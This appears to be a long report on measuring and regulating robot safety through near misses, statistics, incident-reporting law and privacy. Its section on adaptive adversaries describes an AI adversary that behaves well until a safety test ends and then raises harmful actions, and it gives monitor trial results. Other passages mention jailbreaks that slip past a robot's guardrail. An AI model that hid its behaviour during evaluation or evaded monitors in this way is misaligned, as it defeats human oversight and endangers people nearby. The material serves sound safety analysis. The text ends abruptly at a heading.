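In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, working from an insurance company's records, reported 300 events without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, distinguish two claims that grew out of this ratio. The first is that such a ratio exists, so a count of near misses indicates how many serious injuries to expect. The second is that minor and serious events have similar causes, so fixing the causes of near misses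 also prevents injuries. The second claim could be true even if the ratio did not help predict injuries.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio. His data are lost and his definitions of serious and minor injuries are unclear, according to an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP). In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a consultant also criticizes Heinrich for relying on accident reports written by supervisors.

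Manuele, cited by Yorio and Moore, also disputed the claim about causes, arguing that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning from lesser events. In a kitchen, a robot might pass too close to the cooks a hundred times because the aisle is narrow, then burn somebody because a worn gripper drops a hot pan. Widening the aisle would reduce the near misses but would not fix the gripper. One study that Yorio and Moore cite found that minor and serious accidents had different causes, while another, on British railways, found that their causes were consistent.

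Yorio and Moore tested the link between less serious events and deaths in 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. They compared the number of each type of event at a mine in one year with whether anyone died there the next year. The table shows how much one extra event of each type multiplied the odds of a death.

| Event in the earlier year | Effect on the odds by itself | Effect after allowing for hours worked and the other events |
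|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | No clear effect |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Near misses still had an effect after the adjustment, but the less serious injuries did not, probably because of the kind of near miss that US mines must report. They must report specific dangerous events, such as explosions, roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody is hurt. About three quarters of the 22,140 events without injury were falls of rock that could easily have killed someone. An operator who counts every minor contact with a robot, such as a brushed sleeve, should not expect the same result.

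Yorio and Moore's study of mines is good evidence that serious near misses and deaths tend to occur at the same sites. It doesn't show that one leads to the other, because a badly run mine could have more of both. Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between lesser events and deaths. They expect deaths to fall when lesser events do, but by an unknown proportion, and they warn that mines may not have reported every event.

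### What traffic research adds

Traffic researchers have used near misses as a substitute for crashes since the early 1970s, but the ratio of near misses to crashes varies widely between studies. The 100-Car study recorded 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, about 11 to one, according to *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022). A larger driving study, SHRP 2, had about 7,000 near-crashes and 2,000 crashes in 34.5 million miles, 3.5 to one, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024). A 30-day road test in *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) produced 3,374 near-crashes and one crash. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined a near-crash or a crash.

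In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) examined whether roads with more hard braking also have more crashes. They used braking data from Google's in-car software and ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia, and adjusted for the type of road, the number of lanes and the presence of ramps. Roads with more hard braking per mile driven had more crashes in both states, but the link was much stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). If the model used natural logarithms, doubling the braking rate was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The braking data came from a single recent month, so the comparison can capture only lasting features of a road.

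An operator could use near-miss rates to decide which kitchen to inspect first. But a ratio of near misses to injuries that is accurate for one warehouse may be wrong for another, and would almost certainly be wrong for a home.

The argument that near misses and accidents share causes is strongest when the two differ by one small thing. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that a rear-end near-crash easily becomes a crash if the driver behind reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. Similarly, the pan that came within 31 centimetres of Ana could have burned her if she had stepped back. But a count of such passes is little help in estimating the chance that a robot will hand a toddler a knife.

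Near-miss counts also leave out events that the underlying measure fails to detect. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which an existing formula for time to collision identified seven of 15 sideswipes and a new one identified 14. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews 56 sources and concludes that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. An operator therefore needs separate evidence that each class of near miss is related to injuries.

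### Extrapolating from close calls to collisions

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of events more extreme than any on record, such as a flood higher than any previously measured. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the method uses variation in how close near misses came to being accidents, so it needs neither accident data nor a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. It assumes that the process behind the near misses is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond the observed events.

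For time to collision, the calculation has three steps.

1. Record the shortest time to collision in each encounter, and keep only the encounters below a threshold *u*, such as one second.
2. Fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far each of these events went past the threshold. The curve has a scale σ, which sets how far past the threshold events typically go, and a shape ξ, which sets how quickly the most extreme ones die out.
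3. Extend the curve to zero seconds, where the robot and the person meet.

The share of close calls that would be collisions is then

*R* = (1 + ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

If ξ is zero, the formula becomes *R* = e^(−*u*/σ). If ξ is low enough to make the bracket zero or negative, *R* is zero because the curve ends at or before the point of collision.

The table uses an invented threshold of one second and a scale of 0.2, and changes only the shape.

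| Shape ξ | Events under half a second, per 100 close calls | Share of close calls that are collisions | Collisions in 2,000 close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | About 1 in 150 | About 13 |
| −0.1 | 6 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 2 |
| −0.2 | 3 | None | None |

An engineer with 100 close calls would have to choose between predicting 13 collisions and none based on whether eight, six or three events fell below half a second. Chance alone could produce any of those counts. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of the shape estimate is about 0.09 with 100 events, so an estimate of −0.1 is compatible with values from about −0.28 to 0.08. Distinguishing −0.1 from zero with reasonable confidence would take more than 300 close calls. An operator should therefore report the range of collision rates that fit the data and check whether that range changes with the threshold.

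In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared such predictions with real crashes at five junctions in Leeds. They used a driving model trained on real traffic to simulate five separate hours at each junction, then fitted the curve to the simulated close calls. All five predictions fell within the 95% range for the actual crash rate when they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the hours before fitting. At one junction with an actual rate of one crash a year, the same simulated traffic gave a prediction of 1.79 from the separate fits and 0.01 from the pooled fit.

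Even the success with separate fits is modest evidence. That junction had three crashes in three years, so the 95% range for its true rate was 0.21 to 2.92 a year, and an estimate could easily fall within a range that wide. Counting the simulator's own collisions worked much worse, implying 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that had 2.67. Operators who estimate injuries with a robot simulator can expect the same problem, because realistic near misses don't guarantee realistic collisions.

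Data from robots can also violate the smoothness assumption. If a protective stop halts an arm at 0.30 metres, many approaches will end just outside that distance and very few will come closer. A curve fitted to those approaches could imply that collisions never happen, even though the arm would hit someone if a camera failed to detect them. Successful stops don't show how often the camera fails this way, however many are recorded. The extrapolation covers only the risk that remains while the safeguards work, so the operator has to test separately how often they fail.

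### Near misses per hour, per task or per encounter

Exposure is the amount of operation over which events are counted, in hours, tasks or encounters with people. In the mines, the odds of a death rose by a factor of 6.63 with each additional disabling injury. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other events, that factor fell to 1.37. Large mines had more events of every kind, partly because more people worked there for longer.

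The choice of unit can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example of one robot on two shifts.

| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 16 | 4 |
| Hours | 400 | 400 |
| Encounters with people | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Near misses per 100 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Near misses per 1,000 encounters | 2 | 4 |

The night shift is four times as safe per hour because the robot seldom meets anyone, but it is twice as dangerous per encounter, perhaps because the lighting is poor. The hourly rate is better for estimating how many people will get hurt on the present schedule. The rate per encounter is better for judging whether the robot behaves safely around people, and for predicting what would happen if the restaurant put more cooks on at night.

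A count can also rise because staff report more of the near misses. Suppose a robot has 100 near misses in one quarter and staff report 20 of them. The restaurant then adds a report button and widens an aisle. In the next quarter, the robot has 80 near misses and staff report 40. Reports have doubled although near misses have fallen by a fifth. A manager who punished the kitchen staff for the increase would probably get fewer reports and learn less.

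Near misses that the robot detects automatically can help explain a rise in staff reports. If staff reports double while automatic records per encounter stay level or fall, reporting has probably improved. If both rise, the robot or its surroundings may have become more dangerous, provided nobody has changed a sensor or a threshold.

### What a year without injuries proves

When nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. With 95% confidence, the risk per trial is at most about 3/*n*, if *n* is above 30. The limit is the risk *p* at which *n* trials without an event would still happen 5% of the time:

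(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,  so  *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The invented fleet of 10,000 robots does 500,000 tasks a day. A day without an injury gives an upper limit of six injuries per million tasks, or three a day. The limit is that high because a fleet that injured three people a day on average would still have no injuries on about one day in 20.

Small trials provide much less evidence about the risk of injury. To show that the risk is below one in a million per task, an operator needs three million tasks without an injury. The large fleet does that many in six days, but a pilot with five robots, each working at the same pace as those in the fleet, would take about 33 years.

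The trials must also be independent and resemble future use. A thousand deliveries of the same pan along the same aisle provide less evidence than a thousand varied tasks, and the operator can't simply carry the old total forward after a software update that changes how the robot moves.

Near misses seem to offer a way round these large numbers, but by themselves they don't tighten the limit. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses and no injuries in 50,000 tasks. By the rule of three, at most 3% of such near misses lead to injury. Multiplying that by the near-miss rate gives

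(100 / 50,000) × (3 / 100) = 3 / 50,000,

which is the limit the operator would get by ignoring the near misses altogether.

The limit improves only with separate evidence about how often a near miss becomes an injury. If tests with mannequins or data from a similar fleet showed that fewer than one in 1,000 did, the limit would fall from 60 injuries per million tasks to about two. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe splitting the risk into two estimates in this way for cars, and warn that evidence from an earlier system may not fit the current one. If each estimate has 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several such limits compounds the caution built into each, so the product may greatly overstate the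 risk.

### An alarm that updates after every shift

The rule of three assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a failed test until the result looks better gives an unsafe system extra chances to pass. Conversely, checking a safe fleet every day for a bad result will eventually turn one up by chance. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks.

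A running likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the data. Suppose an operator accepts near misses in 1% of shifts and wants to detect a rise to 5%. The ratio starts at 1. A shift with a near miss is five times as likely under the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.01 = 5. A shift without one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 20.

| Shift | What happened | Evidence |
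|---|---|---|
| 4 | First near miss | 4.4 |
| 9 | Five quiet shifts since | 3.6 |
| 10 | Second near miss | 18 |
| 19 | Nine quiet shifts since | 12 |
| 20 | Third near miss | 62: alarm |

If the true rate never exceeds 1%, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often the operator checks. That limit applies to a single alarm. If each of the 10,000 robots had its own alarm, up to 500 false alarms would be expected, so a large fleet needs a higher threshold or a combined count.

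The result depends on when the near misses happen. Two in the first seven shifts would have set off the alarm, but here the second came at shift 10 and left the evidence just short of the required 20. A long quiet period can also make the alarm slow to respond. After 100 quiet shifts the evidence is down to 0.016, and if an update then made the robot dangerous, it would take at least five near misses to reach 20. The operator can prevent this by not letting the evidence fall below 1, but then the one-in-20 limit on false alarms no longer holds.

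The alternative rate also affects which increases the monitor can detect. With an accepted rate of 1% and an alternative of 5%, the evidence tends to grow only if near misses occur in more than about 2.5% of shifts. A robot that had them in 2% of shifts, twice the accepted rate, might never set off the alarm. A mixture monitor averages the evidence for many alternative rates, so it can also detect smaller increases if they last long enough.

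### An adversary who waits for the test to end

All of these calculations use past behaviour to estimate future risk, which fails if somebody deliberately changes the robot's behaviour after the assessment. In October, Singh (2026) proved how much harm this can allow in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. The proof concerns an adversary who can interfere with a system but waits until it has passed its test. Until then, the evaluator's data are exactly what an untouched system would produce, so no analysis of them can reveal the threat.

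Suppose passing allows *H* further tasks without inspection. If an untouched system passes with probability *c* and has harmful events at a rate *p*, and the adversary can raise that rate to *v*, the expected number of extra events is

*H*(*v* − *p*)*c*.

With 1,000 tasks, a rise from 1% to 50% and a 95% chance of passing, that is about 465 extra events. A longer or stricter test doesn't reduce this number unless it also makes untouched systems less likely to pass. The result depends on the adversary learning that the test is over and keeping access afterwards, so cutting off access is a real defence, and keeping the end of the test secret is a weaker one. In one of Singh's experiments, an AI system playing the adversary had only unreliable clues about whether the test was over, but its average estimate of the probability that it was over was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards.

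Singh also ran the waiting strategy on simulated robots working together. After they passed, their planned movements brought them too close to each other in 34 of 36 episodes. Singh measured the distance between planned positions, not contact.

As a remedy, Singh proposes monitoring the system after the test as well, with the power to stop it permanently. The live trial of this idea used software agents doing simulated banking tasks, not robots. An AI adversary could interfere with each of 24 tasks and had access to the monitor's exact rule and current evidence. The reference rate was 5%, the alarm level was 20, and each arm of the trial had 48 runs.

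| | No monitor | One alternative rate (50%) | Mixture of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security violations per run | 12.00 | 4.71 | 3.81 |
| Tasks carried out per run | 24.00 | 16.69 | 12.21 |
| Runs stopped | 0 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 45 of 48 |

The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, but the agents did only about half as many tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation for every two tasks, the 12.21 tasks they did would have produced about 6.1 violations. Stopping early therefore accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The other 2.3 were avoided because the adversary held back, interfering with 68% of tasks instead of 99%. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an adversary.

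A robot operator would face a harsher version of the same trade-off, because a false or early alarm could take a robot out of service during a dinner shift. The method also requires reliable records of what happened, which are easier to get from a simulated bank than from a kitchen with blind spots.

The alarm can sound only after several events. When Singh replayed recorded runs of only four tasks, the mixture monitor would have reduced violations from 2.00 to 1.56 per run. If the events were burns, several people would be hurt before the alarm stopped the robot. Counting near misses lets the alarm sound earlier only if the adversary causes some before the first injury. If the first sign of interference is the robot tipping a pan of oil over somebody's arm, only the guardrails and safety functions can prevent the injury.

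## Who must keep records and report events

Most laws that apply to robots require someone to report an injury, but few require anyone to report a near miss. Nobody was hurt when the pan of hot oil stopped 31 centimetres from Ana. Whether the restaurant or the manufacturer had to keep the record, or tell an authority about it, depends on the country, the type of robot and what the record shows about the robot's design.

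### Logs and serious incidents under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), places its main duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A provider develops such a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it at work, as the restaurant does. A family using a robot at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

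| Duty | Who is bound | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| Retention | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| Post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
| Serious-incident reporting | Provider, with prompt notice from the deployer | Tell the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if somebody dies |

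The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires the logs to capture events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. A near miss with hot oil fits that description, so the system should be able to log it even if nobody has to report it. Six months of logs is too little for a manager to compare this year's near misses with last year's.

The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers to report only serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that providers need not report lesser incidents. Under the draft guidance, serious injuries include those that put someone in hospital or impair a body function, even temporarily.

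A near miss isn't reportable in itself, but the same event may be reportable for another reason. If REK's humanoid had brought down its crane in Europe, the damage to the crane might have been reportable as serious property damage, but the danger to the technicians would not have been.

The draft also limits reporting to harm from intended use or "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider might argue that a jailbreak is neither, but Google DeepMind would find that hard to argue because its model card lists new jailbreaking techniques among the foreseeable misuses.

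After a serious incident, the provider has to investigate, but it can't alter the system in a way that could affect later findings until it has informed the authorities. The European Commission lists software updates and changes to log files as alterations to consider. An engineer who wants to fix a guardrail across the fleet overnight may therefore have to notify an authority first, and should save a copy of the old version either way.

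### Later dates, and a different law for machines

These duties don't bind robot makers yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 formally started on 2 August 2026, but it has no effect until the rules that make a system high-risk apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

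The July regulation also exempted machinery, which includes most robots, from direct application of most of the AI Act. The Commission must use delegated acts to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, argues that this reorganises the duties without eliminating them, but that their effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

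The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, log retention by providers, monitoring and incident reporting. These rules don't include Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs. Unless the Commission or a national law adds that requirement, the restaurant may have no duty to keep the logs it controls.

A robot's AI must also meet two conditions to be high-risk. First, it must be a regulated product or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. AI whose failure endangers people also counts, even if its purpose is convenience, so a VLA that carries hot oil would probably qualify.

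Second, the law must require an outside assessment of the product. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and whose behaviour can evolve. If a VLA controls the robot's movements but an ordinary laser scanner triggers the stops, the robot may not need that assessment, and its AI could then fall outside the high-risk rules.

It is harder to tell which rules apply to home robots. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that come under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws, and it is unclear whether a humanoid is a household appliance. If it is, the manufacturer can assess its safety without an outside body, so its AI would probably not count as high-risk. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation still requires manufacturers of consumer products to report accidents that kill or seriously injure someone, but it doesn't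 require the robot to keep a log.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires robots to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), binds manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. It becomes mandatory after 20 January 2027, according to the software company Onix. Even before the delegated acts, it requires two kinds of record.

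- **For five years:** a log of interventions in the machine and of each version of its safety software, counted from the upload.
- **For one year:** data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, if the machine has some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve.

The one-year record could include the protective stop near Ana and the limit the safety function applied. It would probably leave out the three refusals, unless the guardrail counts as a safety system. An authority that asked for the record would then get roughly the physical log, in which the near miss looks like a routine stop.

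Manufacturers keep both records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. A company that wants to use the data to study near misses therefore needs a separate justification under data protection law.

Robots must also collect evidence of any intervention in their software. A spoken jailbreak changes no software, so it probably doesn't count as an intervention. But the regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, so records of probing are legally important.

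Suppose the manufacturer's engineers discover that a request involving hot oil gets past the guardrail when it leaves out a person's name. The company may then have reason to believe that the robot doesn't conform to the regulation. If the company has such reason, it must correct the fault immediately and, if the robot presents a risk, inform the authorities. Both duties apply even if nobody has been hurt. Because they depend on what the manufacturer knows or has reason to believe, they may discourage it from looking for faults.

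The European Union's machinery regulation mentions near misses in one place. When the Commission reviews which machines need stricter assessment, it considers "serious 'close calls'", and member states must send it the available data every five years. But the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to report close calls to member states, so they may have little to send.

The regulation excludes several kinds of robot, including those specially designed for the military, the police or temporary laboratory research. It also excludes "specific equipment" for amusement parks. In Europe, that exclusion probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose humanoid hired for a show, like the one that kicked the boy in Xinjiang.

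### When somebody exploits a flaw

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a device or network. These include most robots sold in the EU, including home robots. The Act excludes cars, medical devices and certified aircraft, which have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

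The Act defines active exploitation as use of a flaw by a malicious actor without the system owner's permission. This excludes a researcher who jailbreaks her own robot but might cover a stranger who jailbreaks one in a shopping centre. The definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include wording that reliably defeats a guardrail, though a manufacturer could argue that such wording only changes the model's output and leaves the software intact. Failed probing doesn't trigger the reporting duty.

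Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, including those that were only capable of compromising important data or functions. Anyone may report a lesser near miss, but the Act defines a near miss as a security event, such as a failed attempt to take over a fleet's management console. A robot moving a pan too close to a cook because of a bad camera wouldn't count.

### The United States

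Employers must tell OSHA within eight hours if a worker dies because of a work-related incident, and within 24 hours if one is admitted to hospital or loses a limb or an eye. Many employers also have to log lesser injuries and keep the logs for five years. Restaurants, and businesses with ten or fewer employees, are generally exempt from keeping logs but must still report deaths and these severe injuries. OSHA doesn't require employers to report near misses.

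Home robots come under consumer product law. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if they have evidence of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. They must report even if nobody has been hurt, so a few near misses could be enough if they point to such a defect.

The table applies these rules to four invented events.

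| Event | European Union, once the high-risk rules apply | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The pan passes 31 cm from Ana | No incident report, but the manufacturer must act if the record points to a dangerous defect | No report to OSHA |
| Oil burns Ana and she is admitted to hospital | The manufacturer reports within 15 days if the robot's AI is high-risk | The restaurant reports to OSHA within 24 hours |
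| Oil burns a customer, who is admitted to hospital | The same as for Ana | No report to OSHA, because the customer isn't an employee |
| A home robot hands a toddler a knife and a parent takes it away | No accident report, but the manufacturer must act if the record points to a dangerous defect | The manufacturer reports within 24 hours if the evidence points to a substantial hazard |

NHTSA has a separate crash-reporting order for automated vehicles. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies had to report serious crashes within five days and many lesser ones monthly. The order applies if the automation was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't remove a crash from its count by handing control to a person one second before impact. A rule for robots with remote operators would need a similar provision. The order doesn't cover near misses or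 robots that aren't motor vehicles.

Some states require more. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days and to count disengagements, which occur when the automation hands over control or a safety driver takes it. A disengagement can resemble a near miss in which a person prevents the harm. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

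### California's restriction on Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

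Paoletto quotes the DMV's finding of "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions. The DMV's grounds for action didn't depend on an injury. The repeated incursions showed that the remedy had failed, which is a firmer basis than an estimate of how many incursions lead to a death.

The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will stay in place until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the order does not apply.

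This was possible for two reasons that don't apply to most robots. Waymo needs a state permit, so the DMV could restrict one part of its service without banning the cars. The events also happened on public roads, one of them in front of the police and a driver with a camera. A restaurant doesn't usually need a permit for its robot, and if the robot repeatedly moves a pan too close to the cooks, an inspector will probably hear of it only if somebody complains.

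### China

The 2023 guidance on humanoid robots from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets goals for developing the industry, including its safety, but doesn't require anyone to report near misses. General laws still apply. If a workplace accident causes casualties or direct economic loss, the company must report it within an hour of its manager learning of it. Since 2021, makers of network products have also had to report security vulnerabilities to the ministry within two days. Unlike the EU's 24-hour duty, this applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

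### How pilots report near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such events. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

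Analysts read each report, call the sender if something is unclear, remove names and other identifying details, and send out alerts about urgent hazards. Reports about crimes and accidents don't get this confidentiality. The sender keeps a receipt, which can prevent a fine or suspension if the FAA discovers the violation some other way. This protection applies only if

1. the violation was unintentional,
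2. it involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the person is unfit to fly,
3. the FAA has found no violation by that person in the previous five years, and
4. the person sent the report within ten days.

The FAA can still put the violation on record, so the immunity is limited to the penalty.

### When a machine makes the report

A neutral operator would be as useful for robों as for aircraft, because manufacturers may hesitate to send embarrassing records to a regulator or a competitor. The other features of the aviation reporting system need changes to work for robots.

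Immunity for reporting an event would have to protect people and companies, because a robot has no licence to lose and no reason to hide its mistakes. It would suit a tired remote operator who swung a pan clumsily, or a cook who reworded a request. But manufacturers could easily abuse it. If a fleet automatically reported every trigger, its maker would have immunity for everything the fleet recorded, even if nobody at the company read the records.

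Removing names is also less effective at hiding who was involved, because the images in a robot's record may show which kitchen it was in, and the hardware may show who made it. The software version could identify the maker too, but without the version other operators can't tell whether their robots have the same fault. The neutral body would have to hold the full record and publish a shorter one.

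If each of the 10,000 robots in the invented fleet sent one record a day, the fleet would produce 3.65 million a year, far more than the roughly 100,000 reports NASA receives. Analysts could read only groups of similar records and the most serious single events. The robot's record would also lack a person's account of what they thought was happening, which is often the most useful part of a pilot's report. The cook would have to explain "the short way" himself.

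Aviation's Flight Operational Quality Assurance is a closer model for machine data. Airlines routinely analyse data from their aircraft's recorders, for example to find landings that came in too fast. If the FAA has approved an airline's programme, it generally doesn't use the data to punish the airline or its staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts. In return, the airline shares summary data and corrects the problems it finds. For robots, this protection would be better than immunity for each report, because companies would have to fix faults to receive it.

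### Mandatory or voluntary

Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose what to send, and NASA warns users of its database about this. Mandatory reports are more complete, but only for events the company detects. NHTSA warns that crash counts depend partly on how much data each carmaker receives from its vehicles, so a company with better monitoring can look more dangerous.

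Two independent sources can give a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose that in one quarter staff report 40 near misses, the robots record 50, and 25 events appear in both lists. The robots caught 25 of the 40 that staff reported, or 62.5%. If they caught the same share of all near misses, the total was

40 × 50 / 25 = 80,

and 15 events appear in neither list. The real total is probably higher, because both sources tend to catch the most obvious events.

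Fear of liability pushes companies to record less. If a customer sues a restaurant over a burn, a file of 30 earlier near misses could help prove that the restaurant knew about the danger. The EU's new Product Liability Directive weakens this incentive for manufacturers. For products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. A company that had no duty to keep good records may still benefit from having poor ones.

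Trade secret claims can keep the most useful details from the public. NHTSA's order has let companies ask the agency to withhold the software version, the crash narrative and whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for. The public can then count the crashes but often can't tell what caused them. A neutral body that received these details in confidence could at least compare them.

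Thresholds are the easiest part of a reporting rule to manipulate. Suppose two companies run identical robots, and each fleet passes within 0.50 metres of a person 100 times, including 20 passes within 0.30 metres. If the first company sets its limit at 0.50 metres and the second at 0.30, the first reports 100 near misses and the second reports 20. If the law instead required a report for every protective stop, a company could reduce its reports by making its robots slow down earlier, which would be an improvement, or by making their sensors less sensitive, which would be dangerous.

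A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the limit itself and requiring companies to report the whole distribution of distances along with the exposure. It would make sense to require companies to report these counts and any event that nearly caused a death or serious injury, and to keep people's accounts voluntary and confidential. No country has tried this combination for robots, so its cost and effect on injuries are unknown.

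### Sharing probing patterns

The TWA crash is also a reason for competitors to share information. In the earlier example of five requests to three restaurant robots, only the combined suspicion score was high enough to trigger a review. If robot B had come from a different manufacturer, neither company would have reviewed the requests.

Sharing reports of attacks could also teach attackers. A prompt that works is easy to copy and takes no technical skill to use, and it may work on several manufacturers' robots if they use the same underlying model. The danger depends on how much detail the companies exchange.

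| What a company shares | What another company can do with it | What an attacker could learn from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A description, such as "the guardrail misses hot loads if the request names nobody" | Write its own tests | The type of weakness, but no tested wording |
| Vectors of the suspicious requests | Search its own logs for similar ones, if it uses the same embedding model | Perhaps the approximate wording, since text can sometimes be reconstructed from vectors |
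| The exact wording and the robot's response | Reproduce the attack and check a fix | A ready-made attack |

Keeping a prompt secret has limited value once people are sharing it online, because the secrecy may then only keep it from manufacturers. A description of the prompt can therefore go to other manufacturers immediately. Its exact wording should go only to vetted testers until a fix is ready, unless another company needs it to stop an attack already under way.

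The Cyber Resilience Act allows a similar delay, since the authority that receives a report can hold off on sharing it for good security reasons. With robots, the delay may have to last beyond the release of the fix. A robot that is offline for a month stays vulnerable until it reconnects and updates, so publishing the wording on the day of the update would put the people around it at risk.

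## What the records reveal about people and how to limit it

The event record about the pan and Ana contains her name, a colleague's voice and pictures of them both at work. The restaurant keeps it to explain a close call, but a manager could also use it to find out who was slow that evening. Monitoring a robot involves some monitoring of the people around it, most of whom didn't choose to have it there. Research on humanoids has focused on other dangers. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with security or social and ethical questions.

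### What a log exposes

A robot that logs 50 instructions a day has 1,500 after a month. "Bring my insulin" reveals an illness, and "don't let Dad use the stove" may reveal another. Microphones also pick up conversations not meant for the robot. Cameras record faces, letters on the table and the route from the front door to the bedrooms.

Timestamps in movement data also reveal people's behavior, though less obviously. The first task each morning shows roughly when somebody gets up, and a week without tasks suggests an empty house. In a warehouse, the delay between the robot offering a box and a worker taking it measures the worker's pace. If a remote operator takes over, the log also records their mistakes.

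| Person | Did they agree to the recording? | Particular risk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Usually, by accepting the maker's terms | Strangers may see inside the home |
| Household member | Often only the owner did | The owner may read their requests |
| Visitor or carer | Rarely | They may not know that the robot records |
| Employee or remote operator | Perhaps, but refusing could cost them the job | The employer can judge their pace and mistakes |
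| Passer-by | No | The company has no way to contact them |

Giving the owner full control of the records doesn't protect everyone else. A controlling husband who can read the log learns what his wife asked the robot for while he was out, and whether she had visitors.

### The Roomba pictures

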